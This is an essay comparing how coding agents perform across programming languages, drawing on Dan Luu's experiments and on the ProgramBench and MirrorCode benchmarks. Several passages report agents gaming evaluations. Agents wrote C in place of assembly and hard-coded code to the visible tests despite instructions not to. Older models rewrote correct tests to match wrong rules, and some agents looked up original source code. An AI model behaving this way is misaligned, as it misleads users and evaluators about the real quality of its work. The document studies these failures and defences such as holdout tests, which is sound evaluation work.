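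In Java, converting the number 234 to a byte gives –22, which is what a decoder needs, because the correct bits end up in the file. In Clojure, the function `byte` stops the program with an error instead, as tlehman reports in the question *how to cast an int larger than 127 to a byte in clojure*. The solution given there was `unchecked-byte`, which gives –22. Luu thinks the agents perhaps should have used it too.

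People made the same mistake long before there were coding agents. Clojure 1.1 accepted the value 255 and returned –1. The developers added the check while preparing version 1.2, which surprised several participants in a mailing-list discussion that began with Raph (2010), *Help optimizing array-to-integer operation?*. One of them, ataggart, defended the change because numbers that silently wrap around can cause security holes. Another, Josh Arnold, said it would break his programs. He often converts values to bytes for the bits and not the number, and Java's own function for reading a byte from a file returns a value from 0 to 255.

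A decoder constantly converts values in this way, since any byte of the original file may be above 127. But plain English text uses only values below 128, so an agent that tested its decoder on a few English sentences would miss the error, and the program would then fail on a photograph or on French text with accents. An agent with access to the tests would have found the problem quickly and fixed it. The error would then mostly have increased the number of tokens used for Clojure, instead of lowering its score as it did in Luu's experiment.

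The effect on a language's average can be large. Luu does not say how many tests each affected program failed, so suppose it was 10 of the 34, and that the programs had no other faults:

| Effort level | Programs with the error | Average tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 36 of 40 | 25.0 | 74% |
| Ultra | 5 of 40 | 32.8 | 96% |
| Either, with the right function | 0 of 40 | 34.0 | 100% |

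Suppose every program in another language fails one test, each for a different reason. That language would score 97%, far ahead of Clojure at medium and slightly ahead at ultra, even though its agents made more kinds of mistakes. Replacing one function name would move Clojure from well behind that language to ahead of it.

Running more trials would not solve this problem. Forty programs are enough to measure precisely how often the model makes this mistake, but they cover only one mistake on one task. The model might never make it on a task that did not involve raw bytes, and Clojure did much better in Luu's Pandoc experiment.

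The error also has little to do with the argument about types. Clojure is a dynamic language, so its low score counts against dynamic languages in any comparison with static ones. But the programs failed because Clojure was stricter here than Java, a static language on the same platform. Luu still considers the failure a genuine result, because a user who asked this model for a Clojure decoder would probably have received a broken one. A user could probably prevent the failure by adding a line about `unchecked-byte` to the agent's instructions.

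### Faults in the experiment

Luu had coding agents build the experiment, and every time he spent a minute looking for problems he found at least one. Many of them affected a large share of the languages, and some came back after he had them fixed. If a fault that affected ten languages counts as ten, he estimates that he had agents fix more than 100. These are some of the ones he describes, with their likely effects:

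| Fault | Where it occurred | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote C, compiled it and submitted the result | Assembly | Assembly scored about as well as other languages |
| Instructions mentioned a debugger that did not work | Assembly | Agents wasted effort trying to use it |
| A very old compiler (version 0.10) | Zig | Code in the current style might not compile |
| No standard formatter or code checker | Rust | Agents lacked tools that Rust programmers normally have |
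| A ban on the `bytestring` library | Haskell | Agents had to handle bytes in a more awkward way |
| Ready-made code to start from | Some languages | Agents had less to write |
| Unclear instructions for building the program | Some languages | Reasonable programs failed when Luu's software scored them |

An agent also wrote the tests, and at first many of them measured speed, although the agents writing decoders had instructions to disregard it.

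If the first fault in the table had gone uncorrected, a reader would have concluded that the model writes assembly about as well as it writes other languages, when it had actually written C and compiled it. Sharma and colleagues saw strong agents do much the same with Brainfuck, writing Python programs to generate the code. Compiling C would be a sensible way to get assembly code in ordinary work, but it defeats the purpose of an experiment on how well agents write assembly themselves.

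Luu gives several reasons to expect that other faults remain. He has much less experience testing AI than measuring computer speed, where he can usually tell which flaws matter. He also stopped looking while he was still finding problems easily. In about 2007, when he was checking chip designs, he heard an engineer from Sun or Oracle explain how to use the time between bugs to judge how confident to be that a chip was ready for release. More recently he heard that people at Antithesis, a software-testing company, estimate the number of undiscovered bugs with mathematics that ecologists use for rare species. If a naturalist sees new species on every walk, there are probably many more still to find. Luu jokes that at one new bug per minute he doesn't need the mathematics to know that many remain.

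Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI models, told Luu that his tests take a huge amount of time, most of it spent reading records of what the agents did. In Bittker's experience, agents that write tests "are not sensitive enough to the experience of the agent under test". They may give away the answer, or add a reminder not to cheat instead of making cheating impossible.

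The remaining faults could distort the comparison of static and dynamic languages if they affect one group more than the other. Several of the faults Luu found involved compilers, build instructions and code checkers, which static languages usually depend on more than Python or JavaScript do. If the undiscovered faults are similar, they may account for part of the dynamic languages' lead at medium effort. Readers could not check this by auditing Luu's tests, the way he had audited Endoh's, because he had not released the code when he published the essay. He felt that he should, but he called the code a mess and did not know when he would have time to clean it up.

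Luu estimates that bringing the work up to the standard he likes would take at least ten times the effort he had put in. He partly regrets comparing languages at all. Every language needs its own compiler or interpreter, tools and instructions, and each can go wrong separately. He thinks a comparison of testing techniques would have been less work and at least as interesting.

The tests also left out some differences between languages, such as memory safety. A C or C++ program can read or overwrite memory it shouldn't, and an attacker may be able to exploit this with a specially crafted file. Rust prevents most such errors. This matters for a decoder because web browsers decompress data from strangers. Luu asked an agent to check the C and C++ decoders briefly. It reported running them with tools that detect invalid memory use and trying 4,000 malformed or random inputs on each, without finding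 a problem. Luu points out that such a short search doesn't prove the programs safe.

### One ultra run or several medium runs

Luu also used the zstd task to test two ways of spending money on agents. A programmer can pay for one expensive ultra run or run the agent repeatedly at medium effort. For the repeated runs, the programmer can ask the agent to keep working in the same conversation or start each run with an empty context window and the original prompt. Programmers call the method that clears the context a Ralph loop. Its advocates argue that this frees the agent from earlier wrong ideas.

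In follow-up rounds on this task, Luu asked agents to fix bugs without identifying the bugs or the failing tests. He has found that agents tend to make a narrow fix when told exactly what is wrong, but sometimes fix the whole class of errors when told only that something is wrong.

On average, one ultra run gave better results for its cost than repeated medium runs, and its advantage in time was much larger. Luu had given this even odds. Keeping the context worked better than clearing it, as he had expected with 80% confidence. The ultra result is more convincing because the rules favored the medium runs. Luu stopped repeating them as soon as a decoder passed all the hidden tests, whereas an ultra agent could not tell that it had succeeded and might keep working. But this was a single task, and Luu warns that results vary a lot between runs.

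His explanation is that an agent can stick with a bad solution. Clearing the context removes the agent's earlier reasoning, but the bad program is still in the folder, and the agent starts by reading it. In other work, Luu has noticed that having a model throw away code and write it again often works better than asking it to repair the old version. Michael Malis, who is rewriting the Postgres database in Rust, has noticed the same.

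Clearing the context may have made more sense with earlier models. Luu often had to do it on long tasks in late 2025 and early 2026, but has needed to less often since. InfoQ reports that Codex with GPT-6 Astra also has an experimental alternative to clearing the context completely, which lets the agent keep notes when it moves to a new context window and search the old ones.

Because results vary so much, Luu also suggests making several separate attempts and keeping the best, if the cost is acceptable. The Clojure figures give a rough idea of how well that could work. At medium effort, 4 programs in 40 avoided the byte error, so the chance that at least one of *n* fresh attempts avoids it is about

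1 – 0.9^*n*

Five attempts give a 41% chance that at least one avoids the error, and ten give 65%. About 20 are needed to match the 87.5% chance that a single ultra program avoids it. Most mistakes recur less often than this one, so fewer attempts would be enough to avoid them. The programmer also needs a way to recognize the best attempt, which for a decoder means having compressed files whose original contents are known, including some with bytes above 127.

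## Dan Luu's second and third experiments, Pandoc and a board game

For his second experiment, Luu wanted a task that differed from the zstd decoder in subject and in how it was presented. The zstd agents had worked from a specification and never saw a test. He now had agents write a clone of Pandoc and gave them a large set of tests to work from. He compares this to test-driven development, in which a programmer starts with failing tests and writes code until they pass.

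Pandoc is a free program that converts documents between formats, such as web pages, Word files, Markdown (a simple notation for formatted text) and LaTeX (which many scientists use to typeset papers). One part of the program, called a reader, turns the input into a tree that describes the document's structure, and another, called a writer, turns the tree into the output format. For example, the Markdown text `*very* cold` becomes a tree with an emphasized "very" followed by a plain "cold". The HTML writer turns that into `<em>very</em> cold`, and the LaTeX writer turns it into `\emph{very} cold`. Adding an input format therefore takes one new reader, not a separate converter for every output format.

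A zstd decoder is hard to write because it has to follow a few intricate rules exactly. Most of Pandoc's rules are simple, but there are many of them and they interact. For example, a list can contain a table whose cells contain links with emphasized words, and each format has its own syntax for these.

### ProgramBench

Luu took the task from *ProgramBench*, a benchmark that Yang, Lieret and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released in May 2026. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite. For each one, an agent gets the documentation and a compiled copy of the program, which it can run to observe its behavior but can't read. The agent then has to write new source code, in any language and without internet access, that behaves like the original.

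The tests check what a user could observe, such as the text a program prints or the files it creates. Another agent wrote the tests with access to the original source code, and the agents rebuilding the programs never see them. The median program has 770 tests, and a program counts as solved only if the rebuilt version passes every one.

At release, none of the nine models tested had solved any of the programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that, within a week, GPT-5.5 had solved one program at two effort levels, once in C and once in Python. By October, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramGym*, had raised the average of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 34.9% of tests to 55.7%, above Opus 4.7's average. They did this by using separate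 sessions to study the original program, write the code and review it. The share of tests passed is a lenient measure, however, since one failed test can reveal a basic flaw.

The requirement to pass every test is a problem if some tests are unfair. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 programs and reported that no test used a command missing from the documentation. But a critic found two such commands in the tests for seqtk, a program that processes genetic sequences, and an agent would have no good reason to guess that they exist. The company Vetto has since released *ProgramBench Vetted*, its own set of 50 tasks with extra checks for duplicate tests, unfairness and opportunities to cheat.

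In one of the original experiments, the researchers repeated the benchmark but barred agents from using the original program's language. They expected this to stop agents from reciting source code they remembered from training. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did score lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models scored about the same as before. The share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. Agents apparently don't always choose the language they would do best in. But they could still pick any other language, so the experiment doesn't show how the languages compare.

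Luu compared the languages by having agents write the same program in each one. He gave them ProgramBench's materials for Pandoc along with its tests, so they no longer had to discover everything by experiment. The tests also made the task fairer, because agents could see from them which obscure behaviors mattered. He then scored each program on holdout tests.

### Results for the Pandoc clone

Luu found no very strong link between a language's type system and either its cost or its score on the holdout tests. Very terse languages had no general advantage either. Mainstream dynamic languages had led in the zstd experiment at medium effort, but they showed no clear lead on this larger program.

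The Pandoc scores at ultra effort deserve more weight than the zstd scores, which were bunched near the maximum. Pandoc was hard enough to leave room for differences even in such long runs, so a large advantage for static or dynamic languages on long jobs should have been easier to see here.

Clojure did much better on Pandoc than on zstd, largely because agents writing a document converter have little occasion to make the byte error that had spoiled most of their Clojure decoders. Assembly did much worse, and its ultra runs took far longer than the others. Luu thinks a human programmer would have the same trouble. A decoder mostly needs arrays and arithmetic, which a processor's instructions handle directly, but a document converter needs text of varying length and trees that grow as the program reads, and an assembly programmer has to manage the memory for both by hand.

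Luu says that obscure languages again tended to do poorly, but one reader of his charts noticed that J and Factor were much closer to the other languages on Pandoc than they had been on zstd, where they were far behind. The visible tests may have helped, since an agent that doesn't know J well can run a test, see what went wrong and try again. The zstd agents had no tests to run. But the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tests.

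The same problem weakens the evidence against the theory that dynamic languages do better on small programs and static ones on large programs. Luu found that static languages did not do substantially better on Pandoc than on zstd, although Pandoc is much larger. But the change in subject or the presence of tests could have hidden a benefit from size.

### Cheating and holdout tests

Luu could not have trusted the scores without holdout tests. Much of the cheating was harder to judge than printing stored answers, so he could not count the cases. With a count, he might have learned whether agents disobey more often in some languages than in others.

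Suppose one of the visible tests converts a heading and a two-column table of fruit prices to HTML. An agent could write a program that stores the finished HTML and prints it whenever it's given that exact document. Or it could write one that checks for a heading followed by a two-column table and fills in whatever words the document contains. The second program would correctly convert a table of train times, but it would fail if there were a paragraph between the heading and the table. Luu found agents writing code like the second program, which branched according to the structure of the tests but could handle many variants of each one. He writes that agents had tried every degree of cheating between "definitely not" and "obviously".

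Luu didn't ask a language model to decide which programs were cheating because he thinks such judgments introduce bias and random error. ProgramBench's results support him. When Yang and colleagues gave some agents internet access, they had nine AI judges check the record of each run for cheating. For the three stronger models, a majority of judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the programs, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the programs. Holdout tests make it unnecessary to decide what counts as cheating, because code that works only on the visible tests gets a low score whatever the agent intended.

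Having holdout tests did not stop agents from cheating when Luu merely told them not to. Telling them that he would grade the programs on hidden tests worked much better:

| Instructions | Score on visible tests | Score on holdout tests |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of hidden tests | Several agents reached 100% | Poor, because the code was brittle |
| Agents knew about the hidden tests | None reached 100% after one turn at ultra | Substantially better |

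Scores on the visible tests fell even though the programs improved, so anyone who compared the two sets of instructions using only those tests would have chosen the worse set. The same could happen in a comparison of languages if agents found it easier to fit their code to the tests in one language than in another.

Because of these brittle programs, Luu objects to the visible tests that Wu and colleagues used. He doesn't think a few more visible tests would solve the problem. He suggests that generating many random inputs, or checking rules that every output must obey, might help, but he leaves the evidence for another post. Telling an agent about hidden tests that don't exist might also improve the code, but the programmer would have no way to measure the improvement.

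### Memory errors in C and C++

Holdout tests can still miss memory errors in C and C++, because a program that reads past the end of a piece of text may produce the right output instead of crashing. Such an error would matter for a website that converts documents its users upload.

Luu had an agent quickly check the Pandoc clones for errors of this kind. It found them in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. In one C program, a truncated LaTeX table could cause an out-of-bounds read. A similar check of the zstd decoders had found nothing. The Pandoc clones are larger and handle many kinds of nested text, so they have more places for such a mistake.

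Rust's compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and ordinary Rust code stops with an error if it tries to read past the end of an array, instead of returning the wrong data. An agent writing Rust works on memory safety as it goes, so the session's cost includes that work, which the C and C++ agents stopped without doing.

A fair cost comparison would include finding and fixing the memory errors in the C and C++ programs. Luu expects this to take little human effort, since a few seconds of prompting was enough to find some of them. But it would use a lot of tokens, and he thinks it would make both languages cost much more than Rust. He did not have agents make the repairs, so this is an estimate, but it is plausible because an agent would have to search a large program for an unknown number of errors, fix them without breaking anything, and then search again.

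The memory errors are a good reason to prefer Rust to C for a program that handles untrusted files. They are weak evidence about static and dynamic languages in general, because static languages like Go and Java and dynamic ones like Python and Ruby all prevent most of these errors.

### Guards of Atlantis 2

Luu worried that Pandoc was as unusual a task as zstd, because few programmers receive as many ready-made tests as ProgramBench provides. For a third experiment, he wanted instructions more like those people write at work, which can be vague, contradictory or wrong. He chose the rules of a board game, since the people who write them are rarely experts in writing specifications.

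To score the results, Luu needed a program that already played the game correctly. The board games Scout and Azul were too easy, because models could implement them on the first attempt. For a harder game, Guards of Atlantis 2, he already had a version that a model had written so he could play with friends. It had taken only a few hours of his own time, but he estimates that the model worked for a month or two on checking and correcting the rules. Another player, Pedro Oliveira, had independently made a version by guiding a model more closely. When he and Luu compared their programs, they found about ten bugs in each.

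Besides the printed rules, Luu gave the agents an unofficial list of questions and answers, a shorter and clearer summary of the rules, a book of opening moves and comments from players on Discord. He included both the original documents and text versions so that agents wouldn't fail just because they couldn't read a scan. The agents still scored approximately zero in every language.

For example, one card lets a player attack an adjacent unit, after which the player "may repeat once on a different enemy hero". Units include heroes and weaker pieces called minions. The word "different" implies that the first target was also a hero, so on a strict reading, a player who attacks a minion first can't attack again. The designer intended to allow the second attack, and after complaints the card gained a note saying that the player may repeat even if the first target was a minion.

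Other cards use the same wording without that note, and players are supposed to treat them as if they had it, so an agent that reads each card literally will get those cards wrong. An agent that relies on common sense will make mistakes on other cards, because the designer insists that players should follow the rules exactly as written, and on many cards that is correct. Players can't tell from the rules which cards to read literally. Experienced players work it out from discussions and from their sense of how the game should play.

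Luu had seen the results of this when he supervised older models on the same game. When a model found two conflicting rules, it would change one, then change others to match. This fixed some mistakes and created others. The model would even rewrite a correct test to agree with a wrong rule. Eventually the program stopped improving, and the errors just moved from one rule to another.

Since every language scored about zero, the experiment couldn't show any difference between them. It suggests that the quality of the instructions can matter far more than the language. Luu says models can easily implement a much more complex game if its rules are clear. He thinks a model's ability to handle poor instructions matters more to a typical user than its ability to follow something like the zstd specification. He believes somebody could turn hundreds of board games into tests and keep the ones of suitable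 difficulty.

### Luu's predictions

Luu had recorded his expectations with friends before looking at the results. These are the predictions to which he attached a probability:

| Prediction | Probability | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The general claim that dynamic languages are better than static ones will fail | 95% | Seems correct |
| Unusual terse languages such as J will not prove superior | 98% | Seems correct |
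| Static languages will do somewhat better than dynamic ones at ultra effort | 60% | Too little information, but incorrect if he had to choose |
| Continuing with the same context will beat clearing it | 80% | Correct on zstd |
| One ultra run will beat repeated medium runs | 50% | Correct on zstd |

He also expected, very weakly and without giving a number, that faster feedback would help in some way at ultra effort. He doesn't say separately whether this was right.

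The first prediction was fairly safe, because Luu could be right even though dynamic languages had an advantage on zstd at medium effort. His prediction about static languages at ultra effort was riskier, and he judges it a miss. He gave it 60%, and predictions made with that confidence should be wrong four times in ten. Because Luu judged his own predictions, his admitting a miss makes his other verdicts slightly easier to trust.

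He then considers three pieces of advice he had seen people repeat. One is to avoid languages with a lot of bad public code, such as PHP, because models will have learned from it. Another is to use a powerful language like Haskell, now that a model can easily rewrite a program in it. Luu says both appear to be false on his two tasks.

The Haskell result is more surprising than Luu makes it sound. The real Pandoc is written in Haskell and its source code is public, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably trained on it. If agents were mainly reproducing memorized code, Haskell should have had an advantage on this task. It had no obvious one, which counts somewhat against the theory that memorization explains Luu's results, although a model might also translate memorized code into other languages.

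The PHP and Haskell results also count against the common belief that the average quality of a language's public code matters most to how well models write it. One reader of the essay argued that public Haskell code is very good because enthusiasts write it, while public Python code is full of homework exercises. If average quality mattered most, Haskell should do well and PHP badly, but Luu saw neither result. However, he tested only one model on two tasks, and a company can make up for poor public code by training its models on better examples.

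### The link with popularity

Luu finds weak support for the third piece of advice, which is to use a popular language. In both experiments, agents using popular languages tended to produce more correct programs, cost less and finish sooner. He describes the correlation on zstd as weak to moderate.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. Luu doesn't give a figure, but "weak to moderate" often means a value between about 0.3 and 0.5. Popularity would then account for between about 9% and 25% of the variation in scores.

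Even that may exaggerate how much popularity matters when choosing between well-known languages. In an invented example, a coding agent takes the same test in ten languages. It scores 90% in each of the eight most popular and 60% in each of the other two. The correlation between popularity rank and score has a magnitude of 0.70, stronger than what Luu found, yet the agent does no better in the most popular language than in the eighth. A few very obscure languages can produce a correlation like this by themselves, and Luu's experiments included several.

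Luu suspects that models get too little training in obscure languages, but his own set-up may also have contributed. Coding agents built the experiments, and they presumably know how to install and configure Python better than Factor. Luu had more than 100 faults corrected and expects that others remain. If the remaining faults are more common in obscure languages, some of the link with popularity comes from the tests rather than the model's ability.

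### Did Python win?

Several readers thought Luu had missed the answer in his own charts. One wrote that the results clearly favored Python and JavaScript, and that Luu got distracted by Clojure and J. Another, who had studied materials engineering, suggested a method from that field for choosing among options on a chart of cost against quality. The person choosing draws a sloping line, moves it towards the cheap and correct corner until only a few languages remain beyond it, and picks the one farthest from the line. This reader said that Python "obviously comes out on top", and that Luu's failure to mention it discredited the whole article.

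The slope of the line represents how much money an extra percentage point of correctness is worth, and it determines whether the method favors cheaper or more accurate languages. Someone who needs a throwaway script should choose a different slope from someone who needs a reliable decoder. Readers also disagreed about what the charts showed. One replied that Python had no clear advantage across the full set and that F#, if anything, looked better.

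Another reader saw no pattern at all in the zstd experiment, because programs in almost every language passed anywhere from about 20 to all 34 of the tests. That conclusion goes too far, because although such a wide spread makes a single run hard to predict, an average over 40 runs is much steadier. Luu had enough runs to measure fairly well how this model did on this task.

Luu's own reason for not naming a winner is that he tested too few tasks. When he looks into why a language got a certain score, he usually finds a peculiar detail, like Clojure's byte conversion, and it's often unclear whether that detail would matter in other tasks. He says nobody could draw a conclusion about programming in general from one such test, or "even five or ten".

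A simple calculation shows why extra runs don't help much. Suppose a language's score on any one task typically differs from its general level by 5 percentage points, because of details like these, and that single runs vary by a further 12 points. With *T* tasks and *n* runs on each, the typical error in the language's average is

√(5²/*T* + 12²/(*T* × *n*))

These figures are invented, though 12 points is roughly what a spread from 20 to 34 tests would suggest. The results are:

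| Tasks | Runs per task | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 3.8 points |
| 2 | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 4 | 1.7 points |

Adding unlimited runs of Luu's two tasks would barely reduce the error, while spreading the same 80 runs over 20 tasks would cut it by more than half. The error in the gap between two languages is larger, at about 5 points for two tasks with 40 runs each, so a lead of 2 or 3 points for Python would mean very little.

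Luu has seen people ignore a warning like this before. He once compared how often software projects in different languages had broken builds, and cautioned that the projects weren't comparable. Some tested changes elsewhere before adding them to the main version, which would keep that version working whatever the language. Someone connected with a high-scoring language then publicized the result as a victory for that language. Luu recalls that it was Martin Odersky, the creator of Scala.

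Luu rebuts the claim that Python is the best language for agents, but he doesn't fully rebut the more modest claim that it is a sensible first guess. A programmer has to choose some language, and a good result on two tasks is better than no evidence. Luu also finds weak support for choosing popular languages, and Python and JavaScript are among the most popular. He could have said plainly that they did well without declaring them the winners.

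The usefulness of that guess depends on the size of the lead. One reader noted that Python took slightly less time and used slightly fewer tokens than Rust in both experiments, and also scored slightly better. The reader argued that if time and token use are nearly equal, Rust is the better choice because the finished program will run faster.

Testing 20 large tasks in many languages would be expensive, but much cheaper than a similar study with people. In 2014 Luu reviewed the research on static and dynamic languages and found little of use outside a few case studies. In one typical experiment, 33 people fixed errors and filled in missing code in Java and Groovy, a dynamic language related to Java. They fixed type errors faster in Java, and other errors equally fast in both. But the researchers avoided loops and recursion to keep the times from varying too much, and the typical task took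 only a few minutes. Luu writes that nobody would have paid professional programmers to write a zstd decoder dozens of times in every language, let alone a Pandoc clone.

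## Rebuilding whole programs in six languages

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have tested agents on many more large programs than Luu did. For their benchmark MirrorCode, released in June 2026, agents rebuilt 25 existing programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters and a mathematics package. The aim was to find the largest software project an AI can complete on its own, but the agents worked in six languages (Python, C, Rust, Go, OCaml and Ada), so the results also give some evidence of how much the language matters. In the preliminary results, which Rein (2026) announced in April in *MirrorCode*, agents wrote only C, Python or Rust, according to *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*.

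Epoch AI gives each agent the original program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent has to work out the rest by experiment. If the program prints calendars, for instance, the agent can ask for any month. Unix calendar programs traditionally leave 11 days out of September 1752, when Britain changed calendars, and an agent that never tried that month might miss this.

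Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of them are hidden, and the agent can run the rest as often as it wants. A program counts as solved only if the rebuilt version's output, including any error messages, exactly matches the original's on every test, visible and hidden. The agent has no internet access and can't use outside libraries.

Epoch AI also made cheating difficult. It scores each solution on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so a solution can't call the original to get the answers. In one trial, Epoch AI told agents to cheat their way to a high score by any means, and none succeeded with the current version of the software.

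At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents solved 17 of the 25 programs at least once and came within 1% of a perfect score on four more. They had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

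### Which languages ran on which programs

Epoch AI sorted the programs into 10 small ones and 15 medium or large ones. In the original study, agents attempted every small and medium program in all six languages, with a budget of a billion tokens per attempt. For large programs, they had a bigger budget but did not try all six languages. Agents had no time limit. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

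The range of program sizes is useful for measuring models, but it means the 25 programs provide less evidence about languages than their number suggests. The Decoder reports that every model could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, and that no model solved any of the large ones. Differences in solve rate between languages could therefore show up mainly on the medium programs.

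In the MirrorCode paper, Tom Adamczewski, David Owen and David Rein found little sign that the solve rate depended on the language. Python solutions were somewhat cheaper than the others, and Ada solutions used about 25% more tokens than average.

Python is the only dynamic language of the six, so its lower cost fits the popular claim but can't establish it. Models also know Python very well, and the ban on outside libraries probably helped it. Python's standard library includes code for reading command-line options, searching text and handling common data formats, while C's includes much less, so an agent writing C has to build more itself.

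A 25% difference is also small next to the variation between runs. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees, in several languages, and Clark gives the cost as $100 to $400. That fourfold range doesn't isolate the effect of model or language, but a programmer deciding between Ada and Go would struggle to notice a 25% difference on a single job.

### Counting only solved programs

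The token comparison covers solved tasks only. That seems reasonable, since a cheap failure is no bargain, but it can make a difficult language look cheap. In this invented example, an agent attempts two programs in two languages:

| | Python | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Easy program | Solved, 10 million tokens | Solved, 12 million tokens |
| Hard program | Solved, 100 million tokens | Failed after 150 million tokens |
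| Average of solved programs | 55 million | 12 million |
| All tokens used, per solved program | 55 million | 162 million |

Agents used more tokens in Ada than in Python on both programs, yet Ada's average over solved programs is less than a quarter of Python's, because agents solved the hard program only in Python. Comparing only programs that agents solved in both languages would fix this (12 million tokens for Ada against 10 million for Python), but it would still leave out the tokens that agents used on failures.

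If the bias affected MirrorCode, it probably made Ada look cheaper than it was, so the true figure may be above 25%. It is unlikely to be much higher, because the bias depends on agents failing more often in one language than in another, and the solve rates were similar. But agents may still have solved different programs in each language.

### Ada and the supply of training data

Ada is a static language that the US Defense Department commissioned in the 1970s. It has mainly been used in aircraft, railways and other systems where a fault can kill people, and much of that code is private. Epoch AI classes Ada as a low-resource language, meaning models have had little public code to learn from. If training data largely determined how well agents write a language, Ada should have done badly.

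Ada did not do badly in the original study, and a lack of training data may not explain all of its extra tokens. Ada is also wordy, spelling out "begin" and "end" where C uses braces. By the formula used earlier for Clojure, if program text makes up 10% of a session, Ada programs would have to be 3.5 times as long as average for length alone to explain a 25% increase, which is implausible. If program text makes up half the session, 1.5 times as long would be enough. The split isn't known for these runs, but an agent that spends days experimenting and running tests is likely to be nearer the first case, so most of the increase would come from unfamiliarity or Ada's strict compiler.

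Scarce training data alone does not easily explain both Ada's result and the poor scores of J and Factor in Luu's zstd experiment. One difference is that Ada is an ordinary language in most respects, with the same kinds of loops, arrays and named functions as C and Pascal, so a model can apply much of what it has learned from other languages. J programmers work on whole arrays with strings of punctuation, and Factor programmers pass values on a stack.

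The other difference is that MirrorCode's agents could see most of the tests. For example, Ada's standard number-to-text conversion puts a space in front of positive numbers. An agent that forgot this would find out as soon as it ran a test that prints such a number. Luu's zstd agents had no such feedback, which may partly explain why J and Factor did so much worse on zstd than on Pandoc. When agents have tests, a gap in the model's knowledge mostly leads to extra token use, as it did with OCaml on contest problems.

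### Go and Ada on the leaderboard

Epoch AI has since kept a leaderboard for newer models with a different set-up. It leaves out the small programs and tests agents on the other 15 in two languages each, one mainstream and one low-resource. The languages are Go and Ada, "with two exceptions", according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Agents get three attempts at each program in each language, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

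The main leaderboard score is an average over all of this, but a press report in August 2026 gave the two languages separately for three models. In the table below, the standard errors and the numbers of attempts are calculated from those rates:

| Model | Go | Ada | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Attempts per success, Go | Attempts per success, Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 61% | 3 points | 10 points | 1.6 | 1.6 |
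| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 19% | 5 points | 9 points | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 5% | 12 points | 6 points | 5.9 | 20 |

GPT-5.5's rates are far below the 44% it scored at launch mostly because the easy programs are gone.

Fifteen programs with three attempts each make 45 attempts per language. If *p* is the solve rate in Go and *q* the rate in Ada, and each attempt is an independent trial, the standard error of the gap is

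√(*p*(1 − *p*)/45 + *q*(1 − *q*)/45)

A gap usually needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gaps for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are well short of that. GPT-5.5's gap is borderline at 1.9 times its standard error. It amounts to roughly eight successes in Go against two in Ada, so two or three lucky runs could have produced much of it.

The attempts aren't independent, since three attempts at the same program tend to succeed or fail together. But agents face the same programs in Go and Ada, so a program that is hard in both lowers both success rates without affecting the gap. The true error in the gap is smaller than the table shows if each program is about equally hard in the two languages, and it could be larger if some programs suit one language much better.

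Go scores higher than Ada for all three models, which is weak evidence that agents do better in Go. The average gap is about 7 points, with a standard error of about 5, so Ada's true handicap could be zero, or it could be 15 points or more. The leaderboard results rule out the idea that agents are helpless in a language with little public code, but they don't show that Ada is as good a choice as Go.

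For a user, the size of the handicap matters more than whether it is statistically significant. If GPT-5.5's true success rates were 17% in Go and 5% in Ada, and every attempt cost the same, a finished program would cost 3.4 times as much in Ada as in Go. For Fable 5, it would cost 5% more in Ada. Across the three models, Ada's handicap seems to shrink as models improve, as Elixir's did on the LeetCode problems, but the errors are so large that the pattern could be due to chance.

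The time limit could also turn a difference in token use into a difference in solve rate. Suppose an agent needs six days to rebuild a program in Go, and Ada takes 25% longer because it uses 25% more tokens. The Ada run would need seven and a half days and fail, although it could have finished in the original study, which had no time limit.

### What the models may have remembered

The originals are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen their source code in training. Epoch AI tested for memorization by checking whether models could reproduce the original code word for word. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed to rebuild others that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

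The screen supports little more than that conclusion. Agents succeeded on programs they hadn't memorized and failed on ones they had, so memorizing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. These results don't show how much memorization helps. A word-for-word check would also miss things a model may remember about a program without being able to recite it, such as how the original divides up the work, which algorithm it uses, or how it treats an odd case that the documentation doesn't mention.

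Remembering the original program may help agents more in some languages than in others, which could bias the comparison. The original gotree is about 16,000 lines of Go. An agent that half remembers it could write some of it directly in Go but would have to translate it into Ada, so Go's small lead on the leaderboard may come partly from programs originally written in Go. Comparing Go and Ada on programs first written in a third language would help settle this. When ProgramBench banned the original language, only two Claude models did worse, so not every model has this advantage.

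Three of the 25 programs are private, which stops AI companies from training on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. The models may still have been trained on the underlying code if it was already public.

### Comparison with Luu's experiments

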